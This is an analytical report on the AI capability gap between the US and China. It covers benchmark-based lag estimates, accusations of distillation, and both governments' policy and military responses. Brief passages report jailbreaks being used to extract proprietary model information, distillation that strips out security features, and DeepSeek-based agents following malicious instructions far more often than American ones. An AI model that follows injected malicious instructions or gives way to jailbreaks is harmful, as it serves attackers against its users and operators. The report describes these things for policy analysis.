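A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit all the results and converts them to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

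CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 matched models only about two months old. When it released V4, however, the company acknowledged a gap of three to six months, according to The Cipher Brief.

UK AISI has made its own estimate for cyber tasks, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes. Together with Epoch's two averages and scaling01's calculations for Kimi K3, that gives a wide range:

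| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported by The Cipher Brief | DeepSeek V4 and the best American models | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
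| UK AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models and closed models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, on Epoch's index | About 5 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch's four-month figure is the gap between open-weight and closed models, and some Chinese models are closed. It also covers only the first months of 2026, while the seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes the period when China was 14 months behind.

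The two governments' testers mostly agree about DeepSeek V4. UK AISI found that its cyber skills fell between those of GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which is close to CAISI's assessment of its general ability. The low end of the British range comes from GLM-5.2, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which most closely matched a model released 4.3 months earlier. UK AISI puts the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on cyber tasks.

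The choice of tasks explains why the two figures for Kimi K3 differ. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gives 58 percent of the weight in its index to short coding problems and agentic tasks (which a model carries out in many steps with little guidance). scaling01 thinks that index measures everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's, which accounts for how hard each benchmark is. He had to calculate Kimi K3's place on Epoch's index from preliminary results, so the five-month figure is provisional.

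All the figures in the table also measure backward gaps. A government planning its response may care more about how long the rival will need to match today's best model. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will not match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, until March 2027. That forward gap of 11 months is about twice his backward gap for Kimi K3. The projection rests on fitted trend lines, which would be wrong if either country's progress changed speed.

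Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller than an estimate in months does. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart. Less than three weeks later, CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month gap. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, even when their error rates differ considerably. On CAISI's public science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent, so DeepSeek V4 got two and a half times as many wrong.

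A model's ranking also depends on the skill tested and can change within weeks. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, it never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts, while the leading models did so in 20 of 41 on average. The test was preliminary, but Kimi K3 clearly trailed in hacking. In general ability, it fell from third on Artificial Analysis in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released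 new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

Later figures still give different impressions. On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9 percent in May (*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, The Business Times, 2026). On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months. The figures do not contradict each other, because the first is a gap in test scores and the second is a forecast in months. But an official could quote the first as proof that American policy is failing, or the second as proof that it is succeeding.

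Chinese officials also have reason to distrust CAISI, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which decides what chips China may buy. But CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and Epoch, which is independent of the government, also finds that Chinese models are behind.

### Unreleased models and borrowed scores

Public comparisons cover only the models that companies choose to release. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, says China operates models the public cannot use, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than it appears. American companies also hold models back, and Anthropic's employees apparently had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release a finished model, comparing release dates makes China's lag look shorter than it is. Models that governments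 deliberately hide are harder to account for than these delays.

A model can also score well because its training data included the test questions. The score then partly reflects memory, and the model will do worse on new problems. CAISI's private tests are meant to catch this. DeepSeek V4 did worse on them than on public tests, which is consistent with training on test questions but does not prove it, because the private tests also covered different skills.

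In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation. This practice creates a different error, because a model's score can be accurate and still make its developer look more capable than it is. Distillation may also copy some skills better than others. Kimi K3 did much better at coding than at cyber tasks, and The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if American models refuse most hacking requests, leaving few answers to copy.

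scaling01 looked for traces of distillation in the rate of progress. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. He does not consider this good evidence, since it is easier to follow a leader than to lead, and Chinese companies may simply be training for the most visible tests.

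### From a good model to a stronger army

A lead of a few months in AI models may have no military effect, because armies need years to make use of a new model. Aaron Estes, a former American defence official quoted by The Cipher Brief, says that the Pentagon's main obstacle is turning a prototype into a system that troops trust. That step requires clean data, secure computers, clear rules about who may decide what, and connections to equipment not designed for AI. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it cannot build them into weapons or into equipment that has to work when an enemy cuts the connection.

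The country with the worse model could therefore have the stronger army. For example, one country might get a new model in January and take 36 months to put it into service. If its rival gets an equally good model eight months later but takes only 24 months, the rival's army will have its model in service four months sooner. These figures are invented, but Estes similarly says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data.

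Some uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, take much less time to deploy because they require no new aircraft or trained regiments. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and the best American models did so in six or seven. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to break into. Still, a government can probably learn more from test scores about a rival's cyber power than about its tanks or drones, where the delays are longest.

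### Do people overestimate AI or underestimate it?

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that people tend to overestimate what a new technology can do. Her games put players on the brink of nuclear war, with no clear way to win or back down, and gave them a new cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. Many used it despite a warning that its effects were uncertain, and players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most likely to do so. She found that players routinely overestimated cyber weapons, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely.

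Schneider expects AI to inspire the same overconfidence. However, her players overrated their own weapon, not a rival's. Her broader argument covers both cases, since she thinks a new technology can convince a state either that it has an advantage or that it is so vulnerable that it must attack. The games tested only the first belief, and the technology in them was not AI.

By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and skilled forecasters, judged in 2026 that the typical expert was underestimating AI progress. ARC Prize similarly underestimated AI on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Before the launch, it expected that an AI might need far more moves than a person even in the games it could solve, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

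These findings are compatible because the experts misjudged how soon models would pass tests, and the players misjudged what a technology would do in a conflict. A government can make both mistakes about the same rival. It may dismiss the rival's AI companies for years and then, after one of their models gets a surprisingly high test score, assume that the rival's army can already do whatever that model can.

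## How has the United States responded to its picture of Chinese AI?

American officials once thought the United States led China in AI by years, but they now usually put the lead in months. They have responded mainly with economic coercion and faster military use of AI, and to a lesser extent with talks. However, rising alarm did not reliably lead to tougher measures. The government had begun several measures before the events that seemed to cause them, and it loosened limits on chip sales to China while officials warned that China was catching up.

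### The picture before DeepSeek

American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces what followed. In 2019 Mark Esper, the defense secretary, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

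The most important economic measure came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. ChatGPT came out a month later, and some experts then put the United States three years or more ahead, according to Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*. The administration was trying to preserve a large lead, not reacting to ChatGPT or a shrinking lead. A preventive attack rests on the same reasoning, but the administration used trade rules instead of force.

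After ChatGPT, members of the administration grew more worried about AGI. Some people in Washington expected it soon and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The same belief is behind the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, proposed in November 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the defense secretary to give AI projects a "DX rating", which puts their orders ahead of others.

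All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. Its introduction mentions AI only as one of several industries that China wants to dominate, along with aviation, batteries and robotics, and describes no Chinese project to build AGI. The proposal to race was close to a call to arm, but the commission can only advise. Three days before the report came out, Biden and Xi Jinping had taken a political step by agreeing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

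### DeepSeek R1 as a political event

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged that R1 performed as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost 18 percent of its market value, or $589 billion, in a day.

Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, its staff told senior U.S. officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up five months later. Katrina Mulligan, who recounted this at a conference in June 2025, said it was jarring that the first company to catch up was Chinese (The Washington Times, 2025). The estimate was right about the timing, but nobody at OpenAI had expected a Chinese company to be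 first, which in Boulding's terms was an error in the image of China.

The government had also learned the size of its lead from OpenAI, which had products to sell. Mulligan's job was to bring the company closer to military and intelligence officials.

People used R1 to support what they already wanted. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, the same day R1 came out. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign, so R1 cannot have caused it, but R1 made it easier to defend. This resembles Jervis's account of leaders who fit their picture of a rival to a policy they have already chosen.

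The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a harder case. Trump ordered it on 23 January, three days after R1's release and before Nvidia's shares fell, as part of an effort to remove Biden's rules. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international AI diplomacy. Most of the plan is economic but not coercive, since building data centres and removing regulations put no pressure on China. Some of it is coercive, such as stricter enforcement of chip controls, and some is military, such as faster purchases of AI by the Pentagon. The diplomacy mainly aimed to get other countries to adopt American technology, so it was not a political response to China in the sense used here.

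### Looser chip controls in a year of alarm

In its final week, the Biden administration issued a rule that capped how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. DeepSeek released R1 a week later. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits, and in May it withdrew the Biden rule. It reversed the H20 decision in July, the same month as the Action Plan. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

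This sequence shows that a government does not always answer a narrowing gap with tighter controls. Transformer attributes it to the new officials' different idea of what winning meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. Sacks thought that America would win if the world ran on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that had proposed the Manhattan Project, made the related point to The Washington Times that engineers cut off from the best chips look for other ways to solve the problem.

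So the two administrations differed more in their beliefs about AI than in their beliefs about China. Under the decision rule for arming, a government that expects AI to be decisive will act on very slight suspicion of its rival. One that expects AI to be more like an export industry has less reason to deny its rival chips, even if it distrusts the rival just as much. This would explain why both administrations talked about a race with China but made opposite choices about chips. Nvidia's sales are another explanation. The two are hard to separate because the officials who doubted that AGI was near were also open to the chip industry's arguments.

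### Arming in 2026

In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House subcommittee that the United States had held a comfortable lead over China in AI in 2020 but that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*. Those were the last full years of Trump's first term and of Biden's presidency, so he was also blaming the previous administration. He wanted new laws, money and energy for computing, and a programme to export American AI before Chinese systems became the default abroad.

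Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had signed the Pentagon's new AI strategy on 9 January. Under the strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, would build on its lead over "our adversaries" and become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth did not name China. He was talking about military use of AI and Kratsios about the whole industry, so they could both be right. Although Hegseth saw a lead and Kratsios saw one slipping away, both concluded that the country had to speed up.

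The strategy is a military response. Hegseth wanted troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He ordered seven projects, including one to test new ways of fighting with and against AI, one to build AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes, and one to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not written into law. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. CNAS had warned in 2021 about this willingness to cut corners on safety in the belief that a race is on.

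The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment followed in March and called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators that China was the most capable competitor in the field. She did not say what China's AI was for. She was fairly mild about China's intentions in general, saying that it probably preferred to take Taiwan peacefully and that Trump's meetings with Xi had brought progress where American and Chinese interests aligned. A year earlier, according to Dawn, the agencies had been more specific, saying that the Chinese army probably planned to use language models to produce fake news and attack networks.

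Military adoption nevertheless sped up. In June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best available models without delay and seeks a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It also directs the agencies to collect more intelligence on foreign AI, from chips to regulation, and to help American companies protect their models.

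Only part of this was about China. The memorandum forbids any supplier to switch off or alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on, a rule aimed as much at American companies as at foreign ones. It also replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* (2026). The Pentagon was already adopting AI before R1, so a new picture of China can at most have sped up that adoption.

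### The distillation accusations

Just over a week after R1 came out, Sacks accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. Fortune (2025) noted that he did not detail OpenAI's evidence. He expected the companies to deal with the problem themselves over the next few months, and the government largely left it to them for more than a year.

In February 2026 OpenAI sent lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected such activity from China. On 22 April the committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day, 15 months after DeepSeek released R1,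 Kratsios issued a memo to government departments. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls it the first major American response to the companies' complaints.

The Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to extract the abilities of American models. Asia Times quotes him as saying the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to expose proprietary information. He added that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. According to ASIS International, he thought they could appear to match it on selected benchmarks, and that distillation also let the copiers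 strip out security features.

His charge moves the two terms of Singer's formula, capability and intent, in opposite directions. Scores gained by copying overstate China's capability, but if Chinese companies are running organised campaigns to take American technology, and the state tolerates it, China looks more hostile. An official who accepted the whole memo could still be unsure whether China was more or less of a threat.

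The measures were modest. Kratsios told departments to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold foreign actors accountable. He announced no sanctions or blacklistings (The Next Web, 2026). The response was economic and mostly defensive, though the bill in Congress would have added coercion. On 8 September 2026, American agencies returned to the accusation in an advisory on distillation.

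Outsiders find it hard to judge how much distillation matters. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July 2026 that the United States led by six to nine months and would have led by 12 to 18 if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. The first figure is close to independent estimates from CAISI and Epoch. The second is hypothetical, and American companies hold most of the evidence for it in their records of who used their models and how. Chhabra also said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped distillation. If so, the practice is common, but the number of closed accounts does not measure how much the Chinese models gained from it.

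Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) think American unease about China's progress, especially in open models, led to the accusation rather than the other way round, and that the accusation began a new round of technology controls. The timing gives this some support, since Sacks made the accusation within days of being surprised. But unease could also have led officials to look for a practice that was really going on.

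### The list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, shows that the date of a measure can reveal little about the belief behind it. Press reports date the listing to either February or June 2026. According to Kharon, on 13 February the Pentagon published a list of "Chinese military companies" that included Alibaba, and an official then withdrew it from the Federal Register, the government's official journal, without explanation. Herald Business reports that the withdrawal came within minutes and that the Pentagon reissued the list after US-China summit talks. The official version, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), went on public inspection on 8 June and appeared in the journal on 10 June.

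The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the February and June versions of the list almost identical, except that the June version kept two memory chip makers. The Pentagon had therefore reached its view of Alibaba by February and waited four months to act on it. The most likely reason is that the White House did not want to spoil the summit, though no official has confirmed this.

The Pentagon's stated grounds for listing Alibaba are its indirect ties to the body that manages China's state-owned companies and its ties to the industry ministry, not the quality of its AI. Baidu, another AI developer, is listed for the same reasons. Kot found American officials relying on links of this sort. Congress has also required the Pentagon to publish such a list every year until 2030, under a law passed for fiscal year 2021. The list bars the companies from Pentagon contracts from 30 June 2026, but Cleary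 Trade Watch (2026) expects the immediate effect to be limited, given which companies are on it.

### Kimi K3

Chhabra gave his estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead on 15 July. Within a week, new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had convinced many people in Washington that the lead had shrunk from months to weeks, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Tests showing that Moonshot's Kimi K3 clearly trailed in cyber skills came out only after that impression had formed.

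This was the largest change in the picture since R1, and the debate it started was almost entirely about economics. Chow lists three open questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict open-weight Chinese models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. No one in his account raised the question of sabotaging a Chinese data centre. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told him, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." The period when the lead seemed smallest also brought a political response, as the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI.

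### Did the picture drive the measures?

| Date | American picture of Chinese AI | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Perhaps three years behind | Controls on advanced chips | Economic coercion |
| November 2024 | A rival in a race to AGI | "Manhattan Project-like program" | Military, but only proposed |
| January 2025 | R1 matches a leading American model | Biden's safety order revoked the same day | Economic, not coercive |
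| July 2025 | A rival for global dominance | AI Action Plan | Mostly economic, partly military |
| July and December 2025 | Catching up | Chip sales to China allowed | Loosened economic coercion |
| January 2026 | Behind in military use | Pentagon AI strategy | Military |
| April 2026 | Copying American models | Kratsios's memo | Economic, mostly defensive |
| June 2026 | The most capable competitor | NSPM-11 | Military |
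| June 2026 | Companies with ties to the state | Alibaba and Baidu listed | Economic coercion |
| September 2026 | Weeks or months behind | Advisory on distillation; agreement to hold talks | Economic; political |

Perceived capability alone does not decide the response, since the measures do not get stricter as one reads down the table. The strictest economic measure came when China seemed furthest behind, and the loosening came after R1. The military measures rest on a belief that the United States is ahead and should stay there, which would hold whether China were three months behind or three years. Similarly, in the missile gap, the build-up continued after officials learned there was no gap.

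Perceptions still mattered in some cases. The distillation measures make sense only if officials believe that Chinese companies are copying American models. The 2022 controls depended on a belief that AI would be important enough to justify the cost to American chipmakers. In the Alibaba case, officials' beliefs determined which companies went on the list, although the timing probably depended on diplomacy.

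All the military measures in the table are forms of arming, and none is an attack or a threat of one. But the table covers only the public record. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, Trump's memorandum ordered another, and a government would be unlikely to announce sabotage.

### Was the race story manufactured?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue in a paper that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win contracts, avoid regulation and attract investment, though they allow that some believed it. One of the four also wrote an article for Transformer that draws on the paper.

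American AI companies and investors have used competition with China as an argument in their lobbying. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would help China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman had told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, an American commission proposed that the United States start such a project.

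Some policymakers came from the same circle. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission in 2024, became an under secretary of state and has advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

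Transformer also argues that the story is wrong about China. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan mentions it only cautiously. The state has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national project would require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

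This is good evidence that companies pushed the race story and weaker evidence that they created the policy. Officials had their own reasons to worry once Beijing published its 2017 plan. The companies also disagreed, with Anthropic calling for tighter chip controls and Nvidia for looser ones, and both said their policy would beat China. Lobbying might explain which side won under each president, but everyone could use the race story, so it did not settle anything by itself.

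In *Red Lines*, a CNAS study published in June, Remler (2026) argues that Chinese AI poses a real danger. He counts seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and says these systems can already help with cyberattacks. He also reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. A 2017 Chinese law obliges every company to assist state intelligence, and Remler thinks no Chinese company is in a political position to refuse. He warns too that if other countries depended on cheap Chinese models, Beijing would gain leverage over them, even if it had not planned to.

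He is nevertheless almost as critical of the race narrative as Transformer is. He argues that a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack alone is dangerous even if an American model is better, and that a policy based on rankings makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He mostly recommends learning more about Chinese models, for example by publishing a security assessment of each new one within 72 hours. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments, all late, and no Chinese AI developer had faced American sanctions since 2024, a record that is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear drives the government's response.

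The two accounts disagree less than their tone suggests. Transformer denies that China is racing to AGI in order to dominate, which is a claim about intentions. Remler's strongest evidence is about what Chinese systems can do now, and much of it would hold even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. He goes further than his evidence when he treats the nature of the Communist Party as proof of what it will do with AI, because a law that lets the state demand a company's help does not show what the state will ask for. Both sides also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, paid for Remler's study and is Transformer's main funder.

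The story has had effects in China, whoever started it. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there pointed to its first line, about a race for dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

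## How has China responded to its picture of American AI?

China has responded to American AI mainly by trying to catch up and to depend less on American technology. Its armed forces have begun to adopt Chinese models, and its diplomats accuse Washington of using AI to hold other countries back. Chinese military writers have usually described the United States as the leader, so they argue that China should arm to catch up, while American officials argue for arming to preserve their country's lead. Analysts disagree about whether China is also racing to build AGI.

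### AlphaGo and the national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an AI system from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that Chinese censors banned websites from streaming that match live. She suggests this may have been because Google, whose services China blocked, was a sensitive subject.

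China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), held high-level seminars on AlphaGo after Lee's defeat. Kania notes that the PLA, which usually learned from other countries' wars, was this time learning from a game. Its strategists took AlphaGo as proof that AI could help command troops, and some expected battles to become too fast for people to follow.

In a 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to measure AlphaGo's effect. Xiao used synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining cases the event did not affect. Xiao found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in the PLA's publications on AI, and that Chinese military researchers took DeepMind's success as a sign of American power.

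The American government had no part in building AlphaGo, but Xiao concluded that the researchers saw private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities". Patell and Guest (2026) quote this conclusion in *Demonstrating Restraint* and warn that a rival may believe American companies are closer to their government than they are. Kot found that American officials reasoned in much the same way about Chinese companies, although those officials could at least cite shareholdings and military contracts.

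Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University co-wrote a paper on AlphaGo's military potential that became one of the most widely read in the field. In another article that year, he argued that China could make up for a late start in mechanised or computerised warfare, but perhaps not in AI. "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up," he wrote, because China might not have time to do so during a war. Someone who believes this has reason to arm even if the United States seems fairly peaceful, as the decision rule implies when a weapon is decisive.

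In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, the State Council (China's cabinet) published its plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. AlphaGo may have contributed to the plan, but the evidence is circumstantial. Xiao studied military publications, not the State Council's decisions, and other American events happened around the same time. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy, which Chinese strategists saw as an attempt to keep America's military lead by using AI. In 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, and some analysts have found close similarities between them and the Chinese plan.

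China also had its own reasons for the 2017 plan. By June 2017 it had several national technology plans involving AI and a national deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu, according to Kania. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) places the 2017 plan within a wider search for new sources of economic growth. The evidence that American AI as a whole influenced the plan is therefore stronger than the evidence that AlphaGo alone did.

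*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI published between 1988 and 2022. Ninety mention the United States, and the articles refer to it more often than to all other countries combined. The writers mostly admire American AI and discuss catching up rather than overtaking. Meanwhile, prominent Americans were warning that China was ahead. In 2021 a former Pentagon software chief declared that China had already won, while a Chinese article from the same year called AI in Chinese military training "relatively weak". Writers in each country were using the other's supposed lead to call for greater effort.

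The study's sample probably overstates the enthusiasm for AI, since people who write about "intelligent" warfare tend to believe in it. Two of these writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could harm military modernisation, but few others shared their caution.

### Regulation and self-reliance

The government's view of American AI also seems to affect how strictly it regulates Chinese companies. Singer and Sheehan argue that leaders loosen the rules when they think China is behind and tighten them when they feel strong. Between 2020 and late 2022, when many in the Communist Party believed that China had largely caught up, regulators investigated and fined its technology giants. ChatGPT then came out, and in April 2023 regulators proposed strict rules for generative AI, including a requirement that training data be true and accurate. They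 softened the rules by July after scholars and companies objected.

Economic trouble could explain the softer rules equally well. Growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, so the government had reason to ease rules on companies whatever it thought of American AI. The two explanations began to imply different policies in 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan thought this would make Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

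Many saw the American chip controls of October 2022 as a threat to the survival of Chinese AI development. Their early effect was modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But the controls strengthened Beijing's belief that relying on American technology was dangerous, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. Official documents had previously called for international cooperation, but in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that would be "independent and controllable".

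Chips receive the most state support. The main state chip fund dates from 2014, so US export controls reinforced an existing policy. The fund's third round, announced in 2024, was worth 340 billion yuan, up from 204 billion in the second. But domestic progress was slow. MERICS estimates that Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, sold about 200,000 AI chips.

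Xiao's dissertation also suggests that pursuing self-reliance can provoke the pressure it is meant to guard against. In Xiao's model, a government often imposes sanctions when it is about to lose its leverage, not when its leverage is greatest. Xiao uses this to explain why Washington restricted chip sales as China neared technological independence. If Xiao is right, China's efforts to do without American chips encourage export controls, which in turn encourage greater efforts, as in the spiral model but with trade rules in place of weapons.

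A small American concession in May 2025 did not change what Beijing said about American motives. The US Commerce Department first announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated export controls, then reworded this as a warning about the risks of using them. China's Commerce Ministry acknowledged the change but said the guidance was still discriminatory, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025). The Foreign Ministry had already accused Washington of maliciously suppressing China's AI industry. The two governments were in trade talks at the time, so the ministries had a reason to sound dissatisfied whatever they believed.

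### DeepSeek in the armed forces

DeepSeek gave the PLA a capable model that did not depend on American suppliers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reports that the PLA's procurement platform posted dozens of notices for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025. That is a very small share, since the platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 338 suppliers of military AI and found that almost three-quarters reported no state ownership. State-owned companies still led in this kind of procurement, however.

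PLA researchers valued DeepSeek partly because it could run on Chinese chips that are less advanced than the best foreign ones. The chip controls therefore seem to have influenced which AI they recommended, without stopping them from recommending AI altogether. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology thought DeepSeek would be particularly useful in electronic warfare. But researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy found the R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles in the field, while the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

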